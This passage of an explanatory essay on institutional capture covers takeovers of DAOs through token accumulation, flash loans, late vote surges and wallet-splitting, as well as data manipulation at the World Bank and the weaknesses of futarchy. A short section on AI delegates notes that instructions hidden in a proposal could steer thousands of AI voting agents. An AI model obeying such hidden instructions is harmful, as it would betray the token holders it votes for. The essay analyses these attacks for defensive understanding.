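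Later work on Wikipedia suggests that an entrenched group need not become a corrupt one. From at least 2011 until 2020, a few administrators controlled the Croatian edition, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition was similar in size and age and faced similar pressures, but largely avoided these problems. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed people from both communities. They point to a combination of three conditions in the Croatian edition: it was an attractive target, its early leaders gave few others a formal role, and its members preferred personal ties to formal rules.

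Two cases cannot establish a cause, but the comparison fits the mathematics of peer trust. When a few friends choose who gets authority and vouch for one another, newcomers' ratings of them hardly matter. Editors of the Croatian edition had no effective way to remove the group from inside, because the group could block them. They had to appeal to the wider Wikimedia community, whose users did not owe their positions to the group.

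## What happened in organisations governed by token holders

Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) usually have nobody above them to appeal to, whereas the editors of the Croatian Wikipedia could appeal to a wider community. This makes DAOs the fullest real test of public rules combined with dispersed votes. Thousands of people hold governance tokens, anyone can read the rules and the voting record, and software carries out many of the decisions. DAOs also hold a lot of money that could be stolen. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined treasuries of the major DAOs at more than $8 billion.

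### From token to payment

Suppose a member of Uniswap, an automated exchange for digital assets, wants its treasury to pay for a security check. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, describe the procedure that Uniswap used until 2022. Together with the standard rules for binding votes, it works roughly as follows:

1. Holders register their tokens by naming the wallet that will vote with them, either their own or a delegate's. Unregistered tokens cannot vote.
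2. The proposer posts the idea on a forum and then holds two free online polls, which need 25,000 and 50,000 yes votes.
3. Somebody who controls at least 2.5 million votes submits the binding proposal, which contains the code that would make the payment.
4. After a waiting period, the software records how many votes each wallet controls. Tokens that someone buys later do not count.
5. Voting lasts several days. The proposal passes if it has a majority and reaches a minimum number of votes, called a quorum.
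6. The approved code waits in a queue for a day or more, and then anyone can trigger it. No official has to sign the payment.

The record of votes in step 4 stops people from borrowing tokens for a few seconds to win a vote. The lending project Beanstalk let a large enough majority carry out a proposal immediately, and in April 2022 an anonymous attacker used a momentary loan to gain that majority and empty the project's funds. Balietti and colleagues put the loss at $182 million. The queue in step 6 gives users who dislike a decision time to withdraw their money before it takes effect.

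Many DAOs do not carry out votes automatically. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that only 24 hold binding votes on the blockchain, nine of which have no delay before execution. The other 24 vote on a separate website, and nearly all of them rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result, usually requiring a minimum number of them to sign. Those people can block any decision by declining to sign.

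### How few people decide

Average turnout in DAOs is about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary corporations, according to research cited by Balietti and colleagues. Across the 342 DAOs in that research, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 per cent of the voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found even greater concentration. In one, an average of three voters held a majority of the votes cast in Compound, a lending service. In the other, three wallets held a majority in most of the DAOs examined.

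Low turnout gives large holders power even when they own a small share of the tokens. Suppose half of all tokens are not used to vote, and the smaller holders who vote favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with just over 12.5 per cent of all tokens can then defeat it.

A count of voting wallets can understate the number of people represented, since three delegates may each vote for thousands of holders, or overstate it, since one person may control hundreds of wallets. Fábrega and colleagues propose a measure called voting-bloc entropy, which treats people who want the same outcomes as a single bloc. If each bloc *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the votes, one version of the measure is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. For eight independent wallets with equal votes, this comes to 3. If five of the eight always follow the same adviser, it falls to about 1.5, roughly the score of three equal blocs.

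Nobody can directly observe what voters want, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate it from data such as past votes. The estimate is useful, but people who obey one leader leave the same voting record as people who independently reach the same view.

Some evidence suggests that insiders use their position for private gain. Balietti and colleagues cite a finding that people who manage DAO proposals earned 9.5 per cent more than the market when trading the tokens, while other voters earned no significant short-term profit. This looks like trading on advance knowledge of decisions. The public record made the pattern visible, but that does little to deter traders who use pseudonyms.

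### How safeguards concentrate votes

DAOs introduced registration, staking and delegation to make voting safer or easier. Pahari and colleagues show that all three can also concentrate power.

Registration is meant to exclude tokens that should not be used to vote, such as those in the DAO's own treasury. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require it, and in 32 of these, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. The average was 21 per cent. In Uniswap, registered tokens made up about 19 per cent of all tokens in existence, so anyone with 10 per cent would have had a majority even if every registered token had been used to vote.

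Apathy is only part of the explanation, because many holders keep their tokens on an exchange or lend them out to earn interest, which usually leaves them unable to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than all registered voters combined. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should pass the votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers increasingly do with shares. Registration also failed at its main purpose in five DAOs, which let holders vote with tokens they had not yet fully earned.

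Staking means locking tokens away for a set time in order to vote with them. It deters people who would buy tokens, loot the treasury and sell, because their own tokens would lose value while locked. None of the DAOs in the study that use staking had suffered such an attack. But to get the most votes and profits from Curve, another exchange, holders have to lock their tokens for four years. Most prefer not to, and a service called Convex will lock the tokens for them and issue a substitute they can sell at any time. The substitute earns most of the profits but gives them no vote in Curve, so Convex ended up with 53 per cent of Curve's voting power. Similar services control 57 per cent of the votes in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer. Convex's own token holders decide how it votes, so no single person controls Curve, but anyone who wants to capture Curve can now do so by capturing Convex.

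Delegation brings in votes from people who would otherwise not vote, but they tend to choose the same few delegates. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held a clearly larger share of votes than the ten largest direct voters. In Gitcoin, the gap was 19.5 percentage points. The difference was negligible in about 40 per cent of DAOs with delegation. Delegated votes become concentrated partly because a wallet can usually name only one delegate. 0x, the only DAO that let holders split their votes among several delegates, was also the only one where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct votes.

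Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that 16 delegates held more than half of the delegated votes in Uniswap, 13 did in Compound, and one did in ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses. ENS may be a special case, because Pahari and colleagues report that it has let treasury tokens register. Messias and Ide partly blame this concentration on the websites where holders choose delegates, which can list the most powerful delegates first.

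According to avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.48] [Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, ENS has since set aside 90,000 of its tokens for a three-month trial from July 2026 to pay people to move their votes from idle wallets to active delegates. This could make a surprise takeover harder, but it does not by itself make delegates serve the people who back them.

### Do delegates vote as their backers wish?

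Messias and Ide conclude that delegations often do not match what token holders say they care about. Their evidence is thin. They used language models to extract interests from the forum posts of 391 accounts and sorted the accounts into five groups, such as people who mostly discuss finance. They do not report how often delegates voted against their backers' wishes. They also excluded most forum users because they could not link them to a wallet. For Aave, another lending service, only 25 of 3,222 remained.

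Bongaerts and colleagues studied large voters in Uniswap between September 2020 and April 2022, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of its biggest investors. Delegates with fewer votes of their own received more from other people, which suggests that holders wanted to spread power. But delegates with ties to Andreessen Horowitz received thousands of times more votes from others than comparable delegates did. In the eleven binding votes where the firm took part, its affiliates opposed it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm gave away votes to look less dominant while keeping control.

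That is plausible, but one disagreement in eleven votes is weak evidence for it. Most DAO proposals pass easily, so independent delegates would also have agreed with the firm most of the time. The multiple of several thousand is also less impressive than it sounds, because one large gift of votes can produce a huge multiple for a delegate who starts with almost none. A better test would look only at close votes on which the firm had money at stake.

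Merit also played a part. Delegates who had made proposals received about 59 times as many votes from others as delegates who had not, and those whose proposals had passed accounted for most of the difference.

### Compound: a majority on the third attempt

In 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy asked Compound to put 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a vault the group had designed. Token holders rejected the proposal twice but approved it when the group tried again in July.

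Pahari and colleagues reconstructed how the group won. Over four months, it had collected more than 680,000 tokens in 29 wallets, mostly through four exchanges. It had borrowed about 118,000 of these from Compound's own lending service. People on Compound's forum suspected that the group was building up tokens, but they put the total at only about 325,000. Opposition shrank with each proposal, probably because people expected the next one to fail as well. In the last 34 minutes of the third vote, the group cast 82 per cent of all the yes votes, which left opponents no time to respond. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

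The yes votes amounted to under 7 per cent of all Compound tokens. Anyone could see each vote within seconds, but this helped the attackers at least as much as the defenders, because the attackers knew exactly how many votes they needed. Of the 48 DAOs, only Illuvium hides the running count until voting ends.

The group never got the money. While the proposal was waiting in the queue, the group agreed to withdraw it in return for a plan to share 30 per cent of Compound's reserves each year with holders who staked their tokens. Balietti and colleagues say the vote itself sent 30 per cent of the reserves to the group's vault, but they seem to have confused the original proposal with this settlement. The delay therefore worked, though Compound used it to bargain rather than to reverse the vote.

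Whether this was an attack or a successful campaign depends partly on the definition of an attack, since the group broke none of the rules in the code. But company law usually protects minority shareholders, so a majority shareholder who tried to move a company's money into a private vault would end up in court. Compound's code gave minority token holders no such protection.

Compound then gave a veto to a trusted party. Other attacks support this remedy. Pahari and colleagues identify ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, each because someone with the authority to veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out did so. But a veto holder also has to pay attention. Yuan Finance had one who let a malicious proposal through.

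A veto is less tempting to capture than the power to spend, because its holder can block payments but cannot make any. However, insiders can use it to protect themselves, for instance by blocking a proposal to replace them. A less centralised protection against a late surge of votes is to extend voting when the quorum is reached late, as Frax, Angle and Origin do. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. The other 44 DAOs have no protection against a late surge.

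### Steem and Hive: leaving as a check

Steem was a blockchain for a blogging site that paid writers in tokens. Token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run the network, and any change to its rules needed the approval of 17 of them, which was a high threshold in principle.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company behind the site. The company owned roughly a fifth of Steem's tokens but had not voted with them in elections for witnesses. The witnesses feared that Sun would, so they installed software that froze the company's tokens without first asking token holders.

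On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up tokens that their customers had deposited and used them to vote for Sun's candidates. These votes, added to those from the company's own tokens, were enough to replace all 20 witnesses. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after an outcry, and Binance's chief executive said he had thought the request was for a routine upgrade. The old witnesses won back some of their seats, but neither side then had the 17 it needed.

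The 17-of-20 threshold gave so little protection because a holder could support up to 30 candidates, each of whom received the full weight of the holder's tokens. If one bloc had 55 per cent of the votes and another had 45 per cent, the larger bloc could therefore fill all 20 seats. If each token had counted for only one candidate, the smaller bloc could have won about nine seats, and four would have been enough to stop any change.

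Customers had put their tokens on the exchanges to trade them, and probably few expected the exchanges to use them in a takeover. This helps explain why people were alarmed in 2022 when Binance registered tokens to vote in Uniswap. Pahari and colleagues report that Binance soon reversed the registration and called it a mistake. Binance is also the largest holder of tokens in Lido, where holders can vote without registering.

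On 20 March 2020 Sun's opponents launched Hive, a copy of Steem with the same posts and nearly the same balances. They left out the company's tokens and those held by some accounts that had backed Sun's candidates. Sun kept the original network, but many of the writers and programmers who had made it worth buying moved to Hive.

Leaving thus penalised the buyer without a court or a veto holder. It was easy because the software was open and everyone's posts and balances were already public. But it did not protect the tokens people left on Steem. In May 2020 the witnesses then running Steem seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many of whose owners had opposed the takeover. The people who built Hive also decided whose balances to copy, so leaving moved power from one small group to another that Hive's users preferred.

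### Square-root voting

A DAO could limit the influence of wealth by giving large holders fewer votes per token. One proposal is square-root voting, in which a wallet with *w* tokens gets √*w* votes. A wallet with 10,000 tokens would get 100 votes, only ten times as many as a wallet with 100 tokens.

The weakness is that owners can gain votes by splitting their tokens among more wallets. 10,000 tokens give 100 votes in one wallet, but 1,000 votes if spread equally over 100 wallets. *w* tokens split equally among *n* wallets give *n* × √(*w*/*n*) = √(*nw*) votes.

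Bennett and colleagues disprove the claim, made by supporters of the rule, that blockchain fees make it too expensive to split tokens between wallets. Let *c* be the cost, in tokens, of setting up one more wallet and voting with it. A wallet holding *x* tokens then uses up *x* + *c* tokens and gives √*x* votes. The number of votes per token spent is highest when *x* = *c*, where it equals 1/(2√*c*). If *c* is one token, somebody with 10,000 tokens can get 5,000 votes, the maximum, by opening 5,000 wallets with one token each. Quadrupling the fee only halves this to 2,500. At any fee, twice as much money buys twice as many votes, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

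Bennett and colleagues also calculated what this attack would have cost in the ten most recent votes of each of five DAOs, as of April 2026. None of these attacks took place. The table shows the average cost of matching all the votes cast.

| DAO | One token, one vote | Square-root voting with split wallets |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
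| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

These costs are probably too low because they assume that honest holders won't split their tokens among more wallets. A square-root rule mainly disadvantages holders who don't split, so honest holders would have the same reason to do it as the attacker. If they all did, the attacker would again need about as many tokens as they had, and the DAO would in effect return to one token, one vote, with higher fees.

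Square-root voting could work if each person had only one wallet, but ensuring that requires an identity check. Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring each proposal to pass two votes, one under the square-root rule and one with a vote for every token. An attacker would then still have to buy many tokens, but large holders could block anything smaller holders wanted.

### AI delegates

AI agents could address low turnout because they can vote on every proposal, however many there are. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by the makers of a rival voting system, describes a February 2026 proposal to give each member a personal agent that would learn from the member's past behaviour and vote accordingly. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where agents already vote for token holders under preset rules.

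In the largest test so far, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, gave an AI agent 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and asked it to choose the option that would most help the organisation grow. Its choice matched the actual result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, takes this as a sign that language models can already approximate the typical voter.

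But most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94 per cent of the votes on average. In the 156 contests where it received 60 per cent or less, the agent matched the result only 54 per cent of the time. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better. Capponi and colleagues measured agreement with the official result, which is the wrong test for anyone worried about capture. When a group takes over a DAO, the official result is the one that the group wanted, and a good agent ought to disagree with it. In the close contests, the agent's choice had the support of 67 per cent of voters on average, but only 45 per cent of the voting power. This is mildly encouraging, because the agent seems to have sided with the many small holders more often than with the few large ones.

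The agent was no better than people at picking decisions that paid off. The token's price rose after about half of the decisions the agent supported, and after a similar share of those the DAOs had actually made.

In September 2024 Arbitrum, a DAO that runs a faster network on top of Ethereum, lent the votes of 7 million treasury tokens to Event Horizon, a pool for members who had ideas but little money. Event Horizon later switched to AI agents. Its post *The mission* explains that users cared about the decisions but had no time to read the forums, join the calls and justify each vote.

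Several delegates objected to the change. In *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one argued that members had approved a project to involve more people, not an AI experiment, and that nobody had set targets for judging it. This delegate wanted to cut the pool to 100,000 tokens, too few to swing a close vote. Curia voted to close the pool (*Curia Delegate Communication Thread*). Areta also objected to keeping 7 million tokens in the pool but preferred 100,000 to none, because removing active votes would make it harder to reach a quorum (*Areta Delegate Thread*).

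Areta's reason points to a risk for any institution that lets AI systems vote in place of absent members. Once the institution needs the systems' votes to reach a quorum, it cannot easily switch them off, even if members stop trusting whoever runs them.

Personal agents would spread control more widely than a single pool does, but only if they do not all run on the same model. Balietti and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems with hidden instructions. Every agent has to read each proposal, so one hidden instruction in a proposal might win thousands of votes. Owners may also stop paying attention and fail to tell their agents when their views change.

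AI seems more immediately useful for checking proposals than for voting on them, because members can test an AI's warning for themselves, whereas its vote counts without any such test. In 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a private payment service, with a proposal that looked like an earlier one but had an extra routine hidden in its code. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites work on systems that compare a proposal's code with its description and flag differences.

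### What carries over to states and AI developers

No state lets people buy votes on an open exchange, so a takeover like the one at Compound could hardly happen in a national election. It could more easily happen at a company, including an AI developer, because shares carry votes and people can buy them. Steem is the more relevant warning for companies, because the firm behind it chose not to use its votes for years, then began using them after it was sold. Somebody who bought control of an AI developer could likewise change what its models refuse to do, unless a contract, a court or an independent body could enforce the previous owners' commitments.

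Exit is much harder outside DAOs. Hive's founders could copy almost everything of value in Steem within a few weeks. Citizens cannot copy a tax office or a police force, and leaving the country may mean losing their homes and jobs. Customers of an AI developer can switch to a competitor, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. But customers cannot copy the developer's data centres, and switching does little good if the developer's systems might harm people who don't use them.

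Low turnout is common outside DAOs too. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, turnout at the meetings on road spending was usually even lower than in the average DAO. Party branches, trade unions and shareholder meetings can have the same problem, and a small organised group can win there without buying votes. These organisations could easily adopt the DAOs' best defences, which are to keep voting open for another two days if a late surge changes the result and to wait a few more days before spending the money.

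## Judging institutions by measured results

A results-based metric ties an institution's rewards mostly to what happens after it makes a decision, whereas quorums, delays and vetoes regulate how it decides. For example, a roads department might get its full budget only if its roads are still smooth after five years, however it chose the builder. A procedural rule would instead require the department to invite three bids and publish the winner.

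This appeals to people worried about corruption because officials can follow a procedure and still cheat. The town in Bahia that wrote its tender so that only one firm could qualify did, after all, hold a tender. The argument for judging results instead runs as follows:

1. The public wants a certain outcome, such as fewer children with measles.
2. Somebody can measure it.
3. Whoever measures it is independent of the people whom the number rewards.
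4. Whatever improves the number also improves the outcome.
5. Therefore officials who want the reward will serve the public, even if they are dishonest.

Premise 3 often fails without anyone noticing. For example, Albania's prime minister defended the agency behind Diella by saying it had saved citizens 7,000 years of queueing, but that figure came from the government under criticism. Premise 4 can fail even when every figure is true.

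### Two tasks and one bonus

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Suppose a building inspector will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are spent. The city can count site visits but can't measure how well the inspector follows up on suspicious ones. For simplicity, assume the value of a week's work is visiting hours multiplied by follow-up hours, since neither is much use without the other.

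On a fixed wage, the inspector does as the city asks and spends 20 hours on visits and 20 on follow-up, so the week is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the city then adds a small bonus for each visit, the inspector stops following up, because every hour of follow-up means giving up an hour of bonuses. Even if the bonus leads the inspector to work 50 hours, the week is worth 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this a fixed wage is better than any bonus, however small.

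The result is so stark because the inspector finds both tasks equally tiring and the unmeasured one is essential. In less extreme cases people keep doing some of each. If the measure is exact, the best bonus is then

*b* = *V*₁ − *s* × *V*₂

where *V*₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, *V*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *s* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. The table uses invented values.

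| *V*₁ | *V*₂ | *s* | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 10 | 8 | −0.5 | 14 |

In the third row, the city should pay inspectors to make fewer visits. In the last row, the two kinds of work reinforce each other, so a strong bonus is more useful than it first appears. If luck also affects the measure, the best bonus moves closer to zero, because cautious employees want extra pay for bearing the risk.

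Employers can also redesign jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they do best by giving one employee the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another employee the remaining tasks, with weak incentives.

### Distortion and falsification

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for moving it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975 about targets for the money supply. People now use the law loosely to cover two failures that need different remedies. An inspector might distort the job by rushing through 50 hours of visits, or falsify the record by staying at home and reporting 50 hours of visits.

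If an outsider repeats the measurement and gets a different number, the first one was false or mistaken. If the number is the same and the public is still badly served, the city has rewarded the wrong thing.

Independent audits, such as Olken's drilling of Indonesian roads, work against falsification, but they don't reduce distortion and could make it worse. If inspectors who earn a bonus for visits can no longer invent them, the only way left to earn it is to make more visits and neglect their other work.

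### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments measure their own economies, and most want to report high growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite images of night-time lights, which tend to brighten as an economy grows and are hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. A government that did this every year over that period would report that its economy had grown by 75 per cent when it had actually grown by 52 per cent.

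The method cannot prove that any particular government exaggerated its figures, and autocracies might differ from democracies in how much light their economies give off. Martinez allowed for many such differences and the gap remained. The timing is better evidence of exaggeration. According to an early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. Governments are more tempted to exaggerate just before an election, when the structure of the economy is unlikely to change.

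Democratic governments are also tempted to overstate growth. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues report that when democracies overstate growth by about 1 per cent, support for the incumbent later rises by about 0.5 per cent. Voters who judge a government by its reported results may therefore be rewarding it for growth that did not happen.

### Paying for vaccinations

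Foreign donors have more reason than voters to check reported results, but they too have relied on unreliable numbers. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared those reports with household surveys. The 51 countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Based on the survey estimate, Gavi owed $150 million but had paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child immunised.

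Some of the discrepancy was probably error. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) quotes Lim as saying that nobody knew exactly why the figures diverged. Clinics may have kept poor records, or health workers may have felt pressed to meet their supervisors' targets. Eight countries under-reported their progress, which would not have earned them more money. But the gaps started to widen when Gavi's payments began. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 per cent, while surveys found about 50 per cent.

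Official vaccination coverage figures can be badly wrong without any fraud. *Immunization dropout rate and data quality among children 12–23 months of age* describes a Ghanaian municipality whose records implied that 168 per cent of infants had received their first polio drops, compared with 97 per cent in a survey of 600 children. Someone inflating the figures would have chosen a believable number, so the likelier explanation is that officials had underestimated the number of infants, or that families came from elsewhere for vaccination.

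The payments may still have been worth making. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise* used household surveys, which governments cannot inflate by padding their own reports, and estimated that Gavi's support as a whole raised coverage of the same vaccine by about 8 percentage points. That estimate comes from comparing countries over time, not from a trial, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the $20 payments. It does suggest that a programme can produce real gains even when its reported results are exaggerated. Staff at the World Health Organization and UNICEF (the UN children's agency) agreed in Burton, Neil and colleagues (2009), *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, that routine figures should be checked periodically against surveys.

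### When the measurer needs a favour

The World Bank seemed to satisfy premise 3, since it was an outside body that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to do business. Governments wanted to rank high in its *Doing Business* report, and some announced reforms to do so.

In October 2017 the World Bank's Doing Business team approved the final version of its 2018 report for printing, with China ranked 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was campaigning to raise more capital from its member countries, including China. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers the Bank had hired, aides to the Bank's president then asked what would happen if the team counted Hong Kong's data as China's, which would have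 raised China to 70th. After managers dropped that idea, a small group looked for questionable entries in China's data that it could change without affecting other countries' scores. It changed three, and China returned to 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that the Bank's then chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had applied pressure for the changes. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, strongly denied it, as Reuters reported in *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims*. The IMF's board found that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

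Two years later the team altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the report measured. Staff said they had feared losing promotions or contracts if they refused, and they reported the problem to management only after the manager they feared had left. The World Bank (2021) then abandoned the report.

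Measuring again would not reliably have exposed the manipulation of China's scores. The group had chosen entries on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how much credit to give a Chinese law on secured loans, so an outsider might have accepted each new score. The manipulation is visible only when the published version is compared with the one approved days earlier. An append-only log of draft scores, with outsiders holding the root, would have shown that three of China's entries changed after the team had finished. Machen and colleagues recommended routine independent audits and suggested releasing the underlying data to outside researchers, but the final data alone would not have shown the changes.

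### When paying for results worked

In a randomised trial published in 2011, the economists Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses for teachers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 schools earned more if their pupils' scores in mathematics and language improved, while 100 other schools had no bonuses. Independent staff ran the tests. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. In the formula, *s* seems to have been negative, perhaps because children who read well also learn more science.

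An earlier trial in Kenya, by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, was much less encouraging. Teachers could win prizes for good results in the district's exams. Scores on those exams rose, but scores on a separate test with no prizes did not. Teachers were absent as often as before, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams.

One likely reason for the difference is that the tests in Andhra Pradesh included unfamiliar questions that pupils could not answer by rote, so drilling was a poor way to earn the bonus. Both trials involved outsiders who wanted to learn the truth, and no minister's career depended on the answer. The trials show that premise 4 can hold if the measure is well designed, but they provide little evidence about whether premise 3 still holds once the programme belongs to a government.

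### Betting on policies

Rewarding past results does not tell a government what to do next. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed futarchy to fill this gap. Citizens vote on the goal, and betting markets choose the policies expected to reach it. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, on a scale from 0 to 100. An agency will measure it in five years' time.
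2. Somebody proposes a policy, such as a new court for procurement complaints.
3. Two markets open, each trading an asset that pays one cent per point of welfare. One market counts only if the government adopts the policy, and the other only if it does not.
4. At a fixed time, the asset trades at 62 cents in the "adopt" market and 58 cents in the "reject" market. Traders therefore expect welfare of 62 with the court and 58 without it.
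5. The government adopts the policy, and everyone who traded in the "reject" market gets their money back.
6. Five years later the agency announces a score of 66. Anyone who bought at 62 cents makes 4 cents, and whoever sold to them loses 4.

A lobbyist can tell a minister anything without risking money, but moving these prices with a false story means making bets that will probably lose. This advantage over ordinary politics depends on step 6, because anyone who captured the measuring agency could make any policy look good. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs*, Hanson calls for measuring agencies with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption, and enough independence from other institutions. The World Bank's ranking shows how hard these safeguards are to maintain.

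### Forecasts and causes

A conditional price forecasts what will happen if the government adopts a policy, which can differ from what the policy would cause. Suppose a prime minister is considering sacking the head of an anti-corruption office. Traders may expect welfare to be low after a sacking because a prime minister who does this probably has something to hide. The price would then be low even if the replacement were better at the job.

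In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that putting the markets in charge doesn't remove the problem. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B either always lands heads (a 59 per cent chance) or always lands tails. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 if it lands heads. The organiser will toss the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund all trades on the other.

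A is the better coin, but a shrewd trader will pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win $1. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders priced B far above A until the organiser revealed which kind of coin B was.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. Governments can avoid it by announcing when they will decide and letting people with inside knowledge trade beforehand. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that a futarchy could reject about 5 per cent of approved proposals at random, which should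 make the "reject" price more reliable, though the "adopt" price could still be biased.

These remedies work for the coins, where the missing fact comes out at a known time. They work less well when the subject is a corrupt government. Insiders with the most to hide have the least reason to reveal it through their bets, and allowing insiders to trade lets ministers profit from decisions they control.

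### Manipulation and thin markets

An early set of slides by Hanson listed thin markets and traders' incentives to bias prices among the potential problems (Hanson, *Conditional Markets*). He usually argues that manipulation attracts correction, because when someone pays too much for an asset, better-informed traders can profit by selling to them. In laboratory markets that he and colleagues ran in 2006, traders with a reason to mislead did not make prices less accurate.

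*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example in which the correction may be too weak. A consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for useless work. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the proposal passes only if the "pass" price is 2 per cent higher than the "fail" price. The consultant therefore has to keep buying at $1.02, losing 4 cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 on them and still makes a $600,000 profit. The other traders would have to sell 25 million to wipe out that profit. A failed attempt costs the consultant almost nothing, because the market then cancels the trades.

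Cancellation also weakens Hanson's answer. People who sell to the consultant make their 4 cents only if the proposal passes. If they sell enough to stop it, they protect the treasury but earn nothing from the trade.

A commenter replied that real holders would react more strongly, since a DAO that pays one useless consultant will probably pay others. The commenter would value a token 5 to 10 per cent lower over a proposal that took only 1 or 2 per cent. The scheme would then cost the consultant between $700,000 and $1.2 million for the same 10 million tokens, which might deter the consultant from trying it.

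Threats are harder to deal with because they don't require manipulating prices. Suppose a company that supplies a DAO with an essential service demands an inflated fee and says it will withdraw if refused. Traders will correctly predict that refusing would lower the token's price more than paying would, and the markets will approve the payment. A person could refuse on principle to reward extortion, but the rule only compares two prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that reviewers need to screen proposals first. Those reviewers could approve their own schemes and block everyone else's, so futarchy would again depend on a few people who could be bribed.

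### Trials of futarchy

No government has handed its decisions to betting markets, and blockchain organisations have run the main trials. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used futarchy since late 2023. It measures success by the price of its own token, so it needs no agency to measure welfare. In an early test, a trader tried to push up the "pass" price so that he could buy tokens from the treasury on favourable terms. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed, much as Hanson would predict.

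MetaDAO later let other projects raise money under the same rules. In 2025 the markets approved winding up one of them, an investment fund called mtnCapital, and returning its remaining money to token holders. This is a useful protection against managers who would rather keep their jobs. The decision was easy for a market because the tokens had been trading for less than the value of the fund's money, and choosing a health policy is much harder. A token price also reflects only what happens to holders, so the markets could approve a plan that enriched holders by cheating outsiders.

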